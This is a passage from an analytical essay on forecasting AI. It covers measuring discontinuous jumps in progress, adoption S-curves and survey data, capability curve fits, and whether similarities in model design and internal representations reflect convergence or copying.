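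The numbers they cite in support measure rates of progress. Epoch's index of AI capability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and the doubling time of METR's time horizons shortened from seven months to four. These changes are evidence that progress got faster, but they don't show that any one model was far ahead of its predecessors.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

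The largest collection of performance jumps comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It measures the size of a jump as

size = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

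Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a century of progress that arrives all at once after a century without any doesn't count as a jump.

AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump.

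Poor data may explain some of the other apparent jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but the researchers suspect they don't know enough about earlier machines.

The 14 large, robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can affect several measures. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, accounts for two of the jumps, one in passenger travel and one in military payloads. If a new training method raised scores on ten AI benchmarks at once, counting it as ten events instead of one would exaggerate how often such events happen.

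Some of the ten events began a period of faster progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Pyramid of Djoser, which at 62.5 meters was far taller than anything built before it. Within about a century, Egyptian builders had reached 146.5 meters, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. In 1987, a ceramic called YBCO became the first material to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, had no such effect. It lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

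The collection includes two AI trends, and neither had a jump of more than ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

The AlexNet result is much less certain. The winning error rates in the image-labeling contest were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and, with AlexNet, 16.4% in 2012. The error rate had fallen 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet, so AlexNet's drop of 9.4 points equaled almost four years of progress at that rate. Only one year had passed, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives estimates of four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. All three estimates depend on a trend based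 on only two earlier results. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, the first estimate would have been almost six years.

### Why the 32% is a loose upper bound

The researchers looked for jumps where they expected to find them. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and asking on social media, and then investigated the promising ones for which they could find data. This suited their aim of learning how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, but it also made the share of trends with jumps much higher than it would be in an ordinary sample.

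To see how large the effect could be, suppose that 50 of 1,000 technological trends contain a large jump, and that people suggest 40% of those 50 but only 4% of the other 950 because they remember dramatic cases. The collection would then have 20 trends with a jump and 38 without, so 34% of it would contain a jump, although the true share is 5%. We can't correct the 32% in this way because nobody knows the actual rates at which people suggested trends. The 32% could also be too low, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

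The percentage also isn't a chance per year, because some of the trends cover thousands of years and others only a few decades. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which for an AI series would mean a 0.1% chance of one in the next year. But AI Impacts also reports, from the same evidence, that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If an AI series gets five new data points a year, that rate gives a yearly chance of 6.8%, nearly seventy times higher.

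The rate per data point seems more natural for AI, since a jump requires someone to release a new model. But it assumes each release is a separate chance for a jump. If companies split the same progress among more releases, there are more chances with a smaller gain from each.

### A jump in matrix multiplication

An AI-produced result on matrix multiplication from late 2026 shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians have looked for the smallest exponent that any method can achieve for very large matrices, and each advance lowers the known upper limit on that exponent.

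| Year | Proved upper limit on the exponent |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | 2.780 |
| 1981 | 2.522 (first improvement that year) |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 |
| 2026, before October | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

Volker Strassen started the series in 1969 by multiplying two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. With his method, doubling the size of a large table multiplies the work by seven. Earlier in 2026, the record for that factor was about 5.17, and OpenAI's models reduced it to about 4.76 in October.

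The exponent improved by 0.1212, from 2.371177 to 2.25. Between 1969 and the earlier 2026 record, the limit fell by an average of 0.00765 a year, and at that rate the improvement would take about 16 years. Between 1990 and the same record, the limit fell by only 0.00012 a year, and the improvement would take about 1,000 years. At the average rate from 2010, it would take about 770 years.

The rate since 1990 better describes what researchers expected in 2026. François Le Gall, who held the record from 2014 to 2020, said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to obtain. Li (2026) notes in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that the earlier 2026 record beat the 1990 one only in the third decimal place. Measured against the rate since 1990, October's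 result would be large and probably robust by AI Impacts' definitions.

The average since 1969, however, includes big jumps that a forecaster looking only at the years since 1990 would have missed. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage lowered the limit from 2.780 to 2.522, more than twice the improvement of 2026. At the average rate from 1969 to 1979, that would have taken about 92 years longer than the two years it took.

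The slow trend also belonged to one family of methods. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explains that the records just before October refined an approach based on a 1990 identity that combines several multiplications to save work. Mathematicians had already proved that a wide class of variants of this approach could not get the exponent below about 2.308. OpenAI's proof instead started from identities for multiplying polynomials and combined them with a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. Forecasters could tell from the earlier limit that going much lower would require a new approach, but not when anyone would find one.

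The choice of scale matters less here than the choice of period. Most researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, so a forecaster might have tracked the logarithm of the distance to 2. On that scale, the improvement equals 29 years of progress at the rate since 1969 and about 1,230 years at the rate since 1990. But *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof OpenAI released on 24 November that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. By that proof, a forecaster should have tracked the distance to 9/4, which October's result cut to zero.

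The November proof also rules out a faster trend after the jump, because it shows that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. The October proof did not give computers a faster method they could use. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it showed that suitable methods exist without constructing one, and it gave no table size at which they would be competitive. Other mathematicians soon found different proofs. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gives an explicit algorithm, while *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the result beyond ordinary numbers to every number system with the usual four operations.

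The exponent measures one mathematical result, so a thousand-year jump doesn't mean AI in general advanced a thousand years. The example was also chosen after the fact from a large release of AI-generated mathematics, just as AI Impacts' cases came from people who remembered something dramatic. To estimate how often AI causes such jumps, a researcher would have to list, say, fifty numerical records in mathematics now, write down the recent rate of progress for each, and count the jumps over the next two years.

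### The choice of metric

AI Impacts' data suggest that some measures are much more likely to jump than others. Large jumps, robust or not, occurred in 11 of 16 trends in product features such as ship size, in 3 of 8 trends in basic physical quantities such as light intensity, and in none of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job. One possible reason is that many people work on improving a product's main function, and they use up the easy gains as they appear. But even if one in five such trends had a large jump, a sample of only six would contain none about a quarter of the time.

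A narrow measure can also make a jump look more important than it was. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. Grace points out that the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words.

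Steady progress can produce a sudden jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Airplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record improved suddenly, reflecting years of gains in speed. Anyone tracking both range and speed could have anticipated the jump.

AI tests can have the same property. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing rises from 12% to 82%. A test that counts only finished tasks will show a large jump, while one that scores each step will show a gain of nine percentage points. Forecasters who want early warning should track the step scores, but they should also track finished tasks if they want to know when the model becomes useful.

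### A base rate for AI

A ten-year threshold for jumps is too long for the fastest AI series. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, ten years of progress would multiply them by about ten billion. To count as a jump, a single model would have to raise the horizon from 40 hours to 400 billion hours, which nobody could measure. Such a series is almost certain to contain no ten-year jumps, so their absence shows very little. A one-year threshold is more useful, since a year's progress at that rate is a tenfold gain.

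If the next record comes two months after the 40-hour one, it would have to be about 590 hours to be a year ahead of the trend. Measured against METR's longer-run doubling time of 196.5 days, 590 hours would be almost two years ahead. The *Great Eastern*'s lead also depends on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically.

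The null model for a jump is ordinary random variation. In the random walk behind the November 2027 forecast, with a volatility of 0.7, a record set two months after the last one has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being even half a year ahead, which would take a rise to about 190 hours. A real jump of that size would be strong evidence against the random walk, but measurement error alone can be large enough to produce an apparent one, as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A forecaster should count a jump only if the new model's whole interval lies above the threshold.

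After choosing the metric, threshold and reference rate, the forecaster can count past jumps. Suppose a series has had 20 new records, none of them a year ahead of the trend, and five more records are likely in the next year. A rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, which begins by treating every possible rate of jumps as equally likely, gives a chance of

1 − 21/26 ≈ 19%

that at least one of the five will be a jump. That starting assumption gives a lot of weight to high rates. A common alternative, which gives more weight to rates near zero and near one, lowers the answer to about 10%. Twenty records without a jump are too few to settle which is better, and records from closely related models provide even less evidence than the count suggests.

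AI Impacts' figures of 0.1% and 6.8% are for jumps of at least a century of progress, so they can't replace this calculation. They do suggest leaning toward the lower answer, since even trends that people suspected of jumping rarely did so in any given year. A forecaster could reasonably give a 10% chance that, by 20 November 2027, some model will set a record at least a year ahead of METR's 3.6-month trend. For a fair test, METR would have to measure that model and the previous record-holder on the same tasks.

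## Forecasting adoption and where it levels off

AI can become much more capable while its use barely changes. The time horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to its successor in February 2026. But from mid-December to early May, the share of American businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use can also grow without any gain in capability, for example when prices fall or an office program adds a chatbot.

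Forecasters need separate curves for capability and adoption. The share of people who use AI can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off. Time horizons have no such limit, so a forecaster who expects them to level off needs a separate argument.

### The logistic and Bass curves

The usual S-curve for adoption is the logistic:

F(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

F(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, and L is the ceiling. The constant k sets the speed, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption is at half its ceiling and rising fastest. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as non-users become scarce. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/k years, or almost nine years if k is 0.5.

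In a logistic curve, new adopters appear only if there are existing ones, so the curve can't start from zero. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this in 1969 with

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is now the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. To get the number of adopters, the forecaster multiplies F by m, the size of the eventual market. The coefficient p covers people who adopt for reasons such as advertising, whatever others do, and q covers the influence of earlier adopters. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are typical values for consumer goods, about 3.6% of the eventual market adopts in the first year. Adoption is fastest after about six years, when 46% have adopted. If p is zero, the equation gives a logistic curve with k = q.

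Bass modeled first purchases of durable goods, and a first purchase can't be undone. People can stop using AI, and official surveys usually ask about recent use, so survey figures can fall.

### Lags in corn and across countries

The economist Zvi Griliches used logistic curves in 1957 to study how American farmers adopted hybrid corn. For each state, he estimated when hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage, how fast they spread and where they would level off. Iowa farmers went from 10% to 90% in about four years. Alabama farmers started about a decade later and switched more slowly. Seed companies entered the most profitable markets first, and farmers switched faster where hybrids raised their profits more.

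Griliches estimated the adoption ceilings crudely, by trying values until the transformed data lay close to a straight line. By the time Robert Dixon revisited the subject in 1980, hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage, even in states where Griliches had estimated a lower ceiling. A ceiling can rise as a product improves, and AI is improving much faster than seed corn did.

Countries have often differed widely in when they adopt a technology and how intensively they use it. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010, from 15 technologies in 166 countries, that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in when they adopted technologies but widened in how intensively they used them. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito found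 that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. For example, the number of telephone calls can keep growing after every household has a telephone.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

On a logistic curve, adoption grows at a yearly rate of k(1 − F/L), where F is current adoption, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when adoption is near zero. At 5% adoption, that rate is 0.92k if the ceiling is 60% and 0.95k if it is 100%. With k = 0.5, adoption a year later would be 7.8% or 8.0%. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau's survey received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. Even a simple random sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.2 points at 8% adoption, which is as large as the difference between the two forecasts. The forecaster also has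 to estimate k from the same data, and a slightly higher k can offset the effect of a lower ceiling.

The ceiling on adoption can remain uncertain well after the early years. AI use among German firms with at least ten employees rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The table shows projections from two logistic curves that pass through both figures, alongside a null model that adds 11 percentage points every year.

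| Year | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| 2028 | 53% | 62% | 59% |
| 2030 | 58% | 82% | 81% |

The 2027 survey will provide little evidence about the ceiling. A 2028 result above about 57% would be evidence against a ceiling of 60%, but not for the higher logistic curve over a straight line, because their forecasts stay close until 2030.

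These forecasts also assume that k stays the same. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that 7.7% of firms in the European Union used AI in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, would have forecast 8.5% for 2025, but the actual figure was 20%. ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, so firms were increasingly adopting a different kind of product that was still counted as AI.

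Some forecasters choose a ceiling instead of estimating one. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses logistic curves for the adoption of AI agents in five American technology regions. The ceilings range from 78% in New York to 92% in the San Francisco Bay Area, reflecting how much of each region's work Gupta and Kumar think agents could do. They derive their limits for the growth rate k, 0.25 and about 2.1, from two industry forecasts. Adoption would take almost 18 years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling at the lower rate, and about two years at the higher one.

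Firms' own plans provide another null model. In early 2024, responses to the Census survey implied that 6.6% of American firms would be using AI by early autumn (Fortune, 2024). The actual share that September was about 5.7%, according to Allen's figures. Firms' plans at the start of 2025 were more accurate. About 9% expected to use AI within six months, and adoption in June was in line with that.

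### Firms, people and depth of use

Estimates of US AI adoption for late 2025 range from 18% to 78%, partly because they measure different things. The 18% is the share of firms using AI in the Census survey. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function. The figure was just under 10% before the change, and much of the apparent doubling came from the new wording. In manufacturing, the new question added 7.5 percentage points.

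The 78% figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives and estimates the share of the labor force working at firms that use AI. Allen thinks much of the gap arises because large firms use AI more and employ most workers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) also weights the Census data by employment and gets only 32%, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points in the gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the questions, the sample of firms and who answers. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

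Surveys of workers come closer to measuring actual use. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week. All three figures rose by about a third in a year, so daily users remained about 30% of all users. Growth came from more workers using AI, with no sign that the typical user was using it more often.

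Company records can measure depth of use more directly. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is an average of about 26 messages per person, but heavy users can raise the average well above what most people send.

European surveys show rapid growth in 2026, among both firms and people.

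| Users | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in Finland | 38% | 55% |
| Firms in Norway | about 30% | nearly 50% |
| Firms in Germany | 26% | 37% |
| Firms in Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| People aged 16 to 79 in Norway | 54% | 69% |
| Internet users in Latvia | 35.1% | 58.2% |

The Finnish figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), and the Norwegian ones from Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter*. The Latvian figures for firms come from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), and those for people from its *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026).

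In Latvia, AI use is much more common among people than among firms, mainly because of private use. About 53% of internet users use AI privately, but only 25% use it for work. National averages also combine groups at very different stages of adoption. Among Latvian internet users aged 16 to 24, 91% use AI, so their adoption curve must soon flatten. Among those aged 55 to 64, the share tripled in a year to 37%. The main reason non-users give is that they see no need for AI, and a more useful product could change that.

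Firms' use of AI is often shallow. In Finland, 55% of firms use AI, but only 27% have documented guidelines or practices for it, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes a survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized European companies used AI or automated management tools, and most of those users called their use limited and experimental.

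### Older technologies in the same surveys

Several of these surveys also cover older business technologies, whose adoption rates give a rough idea of where AI might level off. The table shows the share of firms using each technology in 2026. The Spanish figures come from INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio electrónico en las empresas*.

| Technology | Finland | Latvia | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
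| AI | 55% | 18.5% | 33.6% |
| Cloud services (paid services only in Latvia and Spain) | 85% | 50.1% | 39.4% |
| Software for planning a firm's resources | 63% | 39.3% | |
| Software for managing customers | 59% | 20.0% | |
| Company website | | 70.6% | |

Companies have sold resource-planning software for decades, yet more than a third of Finnish firms don't use it. In Latvia, 96% of large firms use it, but only 33% of small ones do. AI use there is similarly uneven, at 63% of large firms and 15% of small ones. Most firms are small, so the maximum share of firms that will use AI depends mainly on how many small firms find a use for it.

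An older technology's current share may not be its ceiling, though. Resource-planning software gained 7.2 points in Latvia in 2026, more than AI did. AI is also easier to start using, since an employee can open a chatbot in a browser without installing anything. AI could therefore have a higher ceiling than older business software, but with shallower use. The table also can't show whether AI is spreading faster than the others did, because that requires comparing them at the same age.

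### S-curves fitted to capability

Some researchers have also fitted S-curves to AI capability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which implied that progress had already begun to slow.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a time horizon of about 2.3 hours, so a curve passing close to it would level off below about five hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by November the record was about 40 hours.

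The forecast failed partly because the fit minimized squared errors in the horizon instead of in its logarithm. A tenfold error at one minute then counts for less than a 10% error at two hours, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They offered a plateau only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth.

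Another model in the same study multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the ability developers add by training a model to work through problems step by step. Its curve stayed close to METR's older exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. By November, the actual record was well above both.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its series of horizons because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't build the exponential trend into the estimates.

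Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, compares the Ge forecast with years of predictions that solar power was about to level off. It recommends that forecasters who don't understand a trend assume it will continue for about as long as it already has. In the essay's version of this rule, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. If AI's current trend began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Counting from ChatGPT's release raises the chance to 36%, so the result depends heavily on when the forecaster thinks the trend began.

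### Stacked S-curves

Even if one technology levels off, its successor can keep overall progress going. The essay gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines, each with its own S-curve, before stopping at about 3,500 kilometers an hour.

In February 2025, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied this idea to AI by adding several logistic curves together:

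L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is the starting value, and each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ, which is larger for slower waves. Three waves were fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

| Wave | Systems added | Midpoint | Width in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 | 2.3 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 7.3 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 4.3 |

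They predicted that growth would be fastest around 2024 and that, without a fundamental breakthrough, the third wave would level off between 2035 and 2040. The total in 2040 would be about twice that of 2023. They concluded that AI is unlikely to surpass humans in every area in the foreseeable future.

It is too early to judge the predicted peak. On the fitted curve, new systems appear only 3% more slowly at the start of 2026 than at the peak, a difference too small to distinguish from yearly variation. By 2030 the rate should be about a third below the peak, which would be much easier to detect. A similar curve for research papers on language processing can be tested sooner. Its midpoint is early 2022, before ChatGPT, and it implies new papers were appearing at only half the peak rate by the start of 2026.

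Neither count measures capability, so a peak in the number of systems wouldn't show that AI progress had slowed. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both rose faster after early 2024 than before.

The deeper objection is that stacked curves can fit almost any history. Each extra wave adds three adjustable parameters, so a forecaster can explain any unexpected growth by adding another wave. In the data of Jin and colleagues, stacked curves explain 99.96% of the variation. A formula often used for financial bubbles, in which growth follows a very different path toward a critical date, explains 99.95%. The two remain practically tied after a standard adjustment for the number of parameters.

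A stacked curve also can't predict a wave that hasn't started. The first two waves add up to about 79 systems, so a forecaster who knew their final sizes but didn't know a third was coming would have expected the total to level off near there. By 2023, the fitted total was almost ten times that.

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, attribute new growth to a moving ceiling. In their model, each technology grows logistically, and its ceiling rises when related technologies are more developed than it is. Better chips, for instance, could raise the ceiling for language models. When they add investment and demand, the model can also produce chaotic booms and busts. The mechanism is plausible, but like the adjacent-possible equation, it fits almost any record unless someone measures its parameters independently.

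Hugging Face as a whole keeps growing, but Laufer and colleagues found that its ten largest model families each follow an S-curve. Part of that shape comes from using a cumulative count, which can only rise or stay flat. The site also dates every model created before 2 March 2022 to that day, so older families seem to start with a jump.

Still, these families allow a test in which the forecaster cannot add waves afterward. A forecaster could predict that the same ten families together will gain fewer new derivatives in 2027 than in 2025, while the site as a whole gains more. Under the null model, the ten would keep their 2025 share of new uploads, so their yearly gains would rise with the site's.

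## Telling convergent design from copying

The ten large model families on Hugging Face compete for developers, yet most of their models follow the same basic plan. The cause of this resemblance affects what a forecaster can conclude from it. If model makers keep reaching a design independently, it probably suits the problem, and a newcomer unfamiliar with their work should reach it too. But if they copied one another, the whole industry might have adopted a different design had the first maker chosen differently.

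| Explanation | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry | Two derivatives of one Llama model have the same number of layers | Weights or records lead back to one parent |
| Borrowing | Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a form of attention that DeepSeek developed | The feature appears after the borrower could have seen it, and arbitrary details match |
| Shared inputs | Two unrelated models repeat an error from the same web page | The resemblance fades when the training data differ |
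| Independent arrival | Two teams with no access to each other's work choose the same design | The function matches, but arbitrary details differ |

Similar designs show that the problem dictates the solution only if they arose independently, which is called convergence. Checking whether the designs share arbitrary details helps to rule out copying, just as scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied from the odd mistakes the two share. For example, two calculators that make the same rare error probably have a common designer, which we couldn't infer from their both adding correctly.

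### Five labs and two origins

Suppose that five AI labs all use the same one of two rival design features. If each lab had chosen independently and was equally likely to choose either, all five would match only one time in 16. If the problem dictated the feature, they would match every time. The match therefore multiplies the odds of the second explanation over the first by 16.

Now suppose the family tree shows only two origins. Lab A invented the feature, lab B hired A's engineers, and lab C used A's published code. Lab D invented it separately, and lab E followed D's paper. Two random choices match half the time, so the odds only double. If D's engineers had read about A's work, there is one origin and the match is no evidence.

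The number of workable alternatives matters as much as the number of origins. If there were ten equally good designs instead of two, a match between two independent origins would multiply the odds by ten. Researchers rarely know how many alternatives would have worked, because nobody built most of them.

Labs also adopt features in bundles. Foster and Evans describe how inventors combine several existing features into a unit that later inventors adopt whole. A lab that adopts DeepSeek-V3's design gets its router, its small experts and its form of attention together, so three matching features may reflect one decision.

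Copying can still provide some evidence about the problem if the copier tried other options first. Moonshot tested many architectures before it settled on DeepSeek's, so its choice is better evidence for the design than copying without testing would have been. But the evidence covers only the alternatives Moonshot tried, at the scale it tried them.

### How three features spread among AI developers

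Nearly all current large language models are decoder-only transformers, a design with a well-documented origin. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 as an encoder-decoder network for translation. Another Google team dropped the encoder in early 2018. A few months later, OpenAI used a decoder-only transformer for its first GPT model and cited that team's paper.

The design then spread through staff moves and shared model weights. Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and two of Mistral's three founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Llama's weights gave other developers a working example to study and modify. The design seems to have had one origin and many adopters, so the number of companies using it is poor evidence that intelligence requires it. Better evidence is that most developers later moved away from encoder-decoder models,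 even though Google and others had built strong ones.

Mixture-of-experts layers, like those in Kimi K2, date back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied the idea to large language models in 2017, and Google later combined it with transformers. Mistral released the weights of a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. DeepSeek published a version with many small experts the next month, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on that version's successor. Most of this spread also happened through papers and released weights.

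Reasoning training is closer to a case of labs arriving at the same design independently. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems step by step, but it kept the method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods within days of each other. Both rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. Neither searched through a tree of possible steps or trained a separate model to score each step, though many researchers had expected to need these more elaborate techniques.

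The two companies could not have copied this recipe from o1 itself. Foster and Evans point out that working out how a product was made by examining it is harder than Gould's remark about wheels and snowshoes implies, and often takes something like an apprenticeship. The companies arrived at similar methods separately, but both had learned from o1 that the approach worked, and both knew the same research on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then released its model's weights, so similar methods at companies that started later are much weaker evidence of convergent design.

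Copied designs can make models resemble each other internally. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that behaviors common to many networks have appeared increasingly often as developers scaled up their systems and converged on best practices.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

When a neural network processes a sentence or an image, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks with different training goals, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". If they are right, a language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on images would come to represent dogs in similar ways.

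Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, summarizes three proposed reasons why different neural networks might learn similar representations. Training tends to find simple solutions. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two architectures are more likely to share a good one. And training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them.

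Matching behavior doesn't guarantee matching internals. A machine with two internal states and a machine with four can both print 0 and 1 alternately. These two share a structure, because merging pairs of states turns the larger machine into the smaller one. But Cifuentes proves that for some simple behaviors, unrestricted machines need not share even an approximate structure. For the smallest possible machines of a more restricted, linear kind, a small difference in behavior implies only a proportionally small difference in structure. This result supports the hypothesis if real networks contain something close to these minimal machines, which is still an open question.

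*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data without this showing that there is a single underlying reality for them to discover. Forecasters need only the weaker claim that networks converge, but even that requires ruling out shared inputs, because most large models learn from much the same public text.

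### What the similarity scores measure

Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare their representations number by number. Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, instead compares the patterns across a set of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X has a row for each input and a column for each unit of the first network, and Y is the same for the second network. Both have each column's average subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each network has one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling a network's representation doesn't change it.

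Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can be high for networks that have nothing in common. If two networks' activations were independent random noise, with p units and n inputs each, their CKA would be about p/(p + n). With 800 inputs and 4,096 units, a common width for a model of seven billion parameters, CKA would be about 0.84. In representations this wide, the noise places all inputs about equally far apart in both networks, and that shared pattern raises CKA.

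Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is less vulnerable to this problem. For each input, the researcher lists the k inputs closest to it in each network and calculates the share of inputs that the two lists have in common. With 800 inputs and k = 5, unrelated networks would have an overlap of only about 0.6%. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets if k stays fixed, and is stable if k grows in proportion. In a small set, the nearest neighbors of a spaniel picture may be dogs of any breed, while in a huge set they will be spaniels in the same pose, which a language model is less likely to group together.

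Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, which is about what happens as models grow. They corrected for it by repeatedly shuffling the inputs, so that one network's response to a picture was paired with the other's response to a different picture, and recalculating the score each time. They then counted only similarity beyond the shuffled scores.

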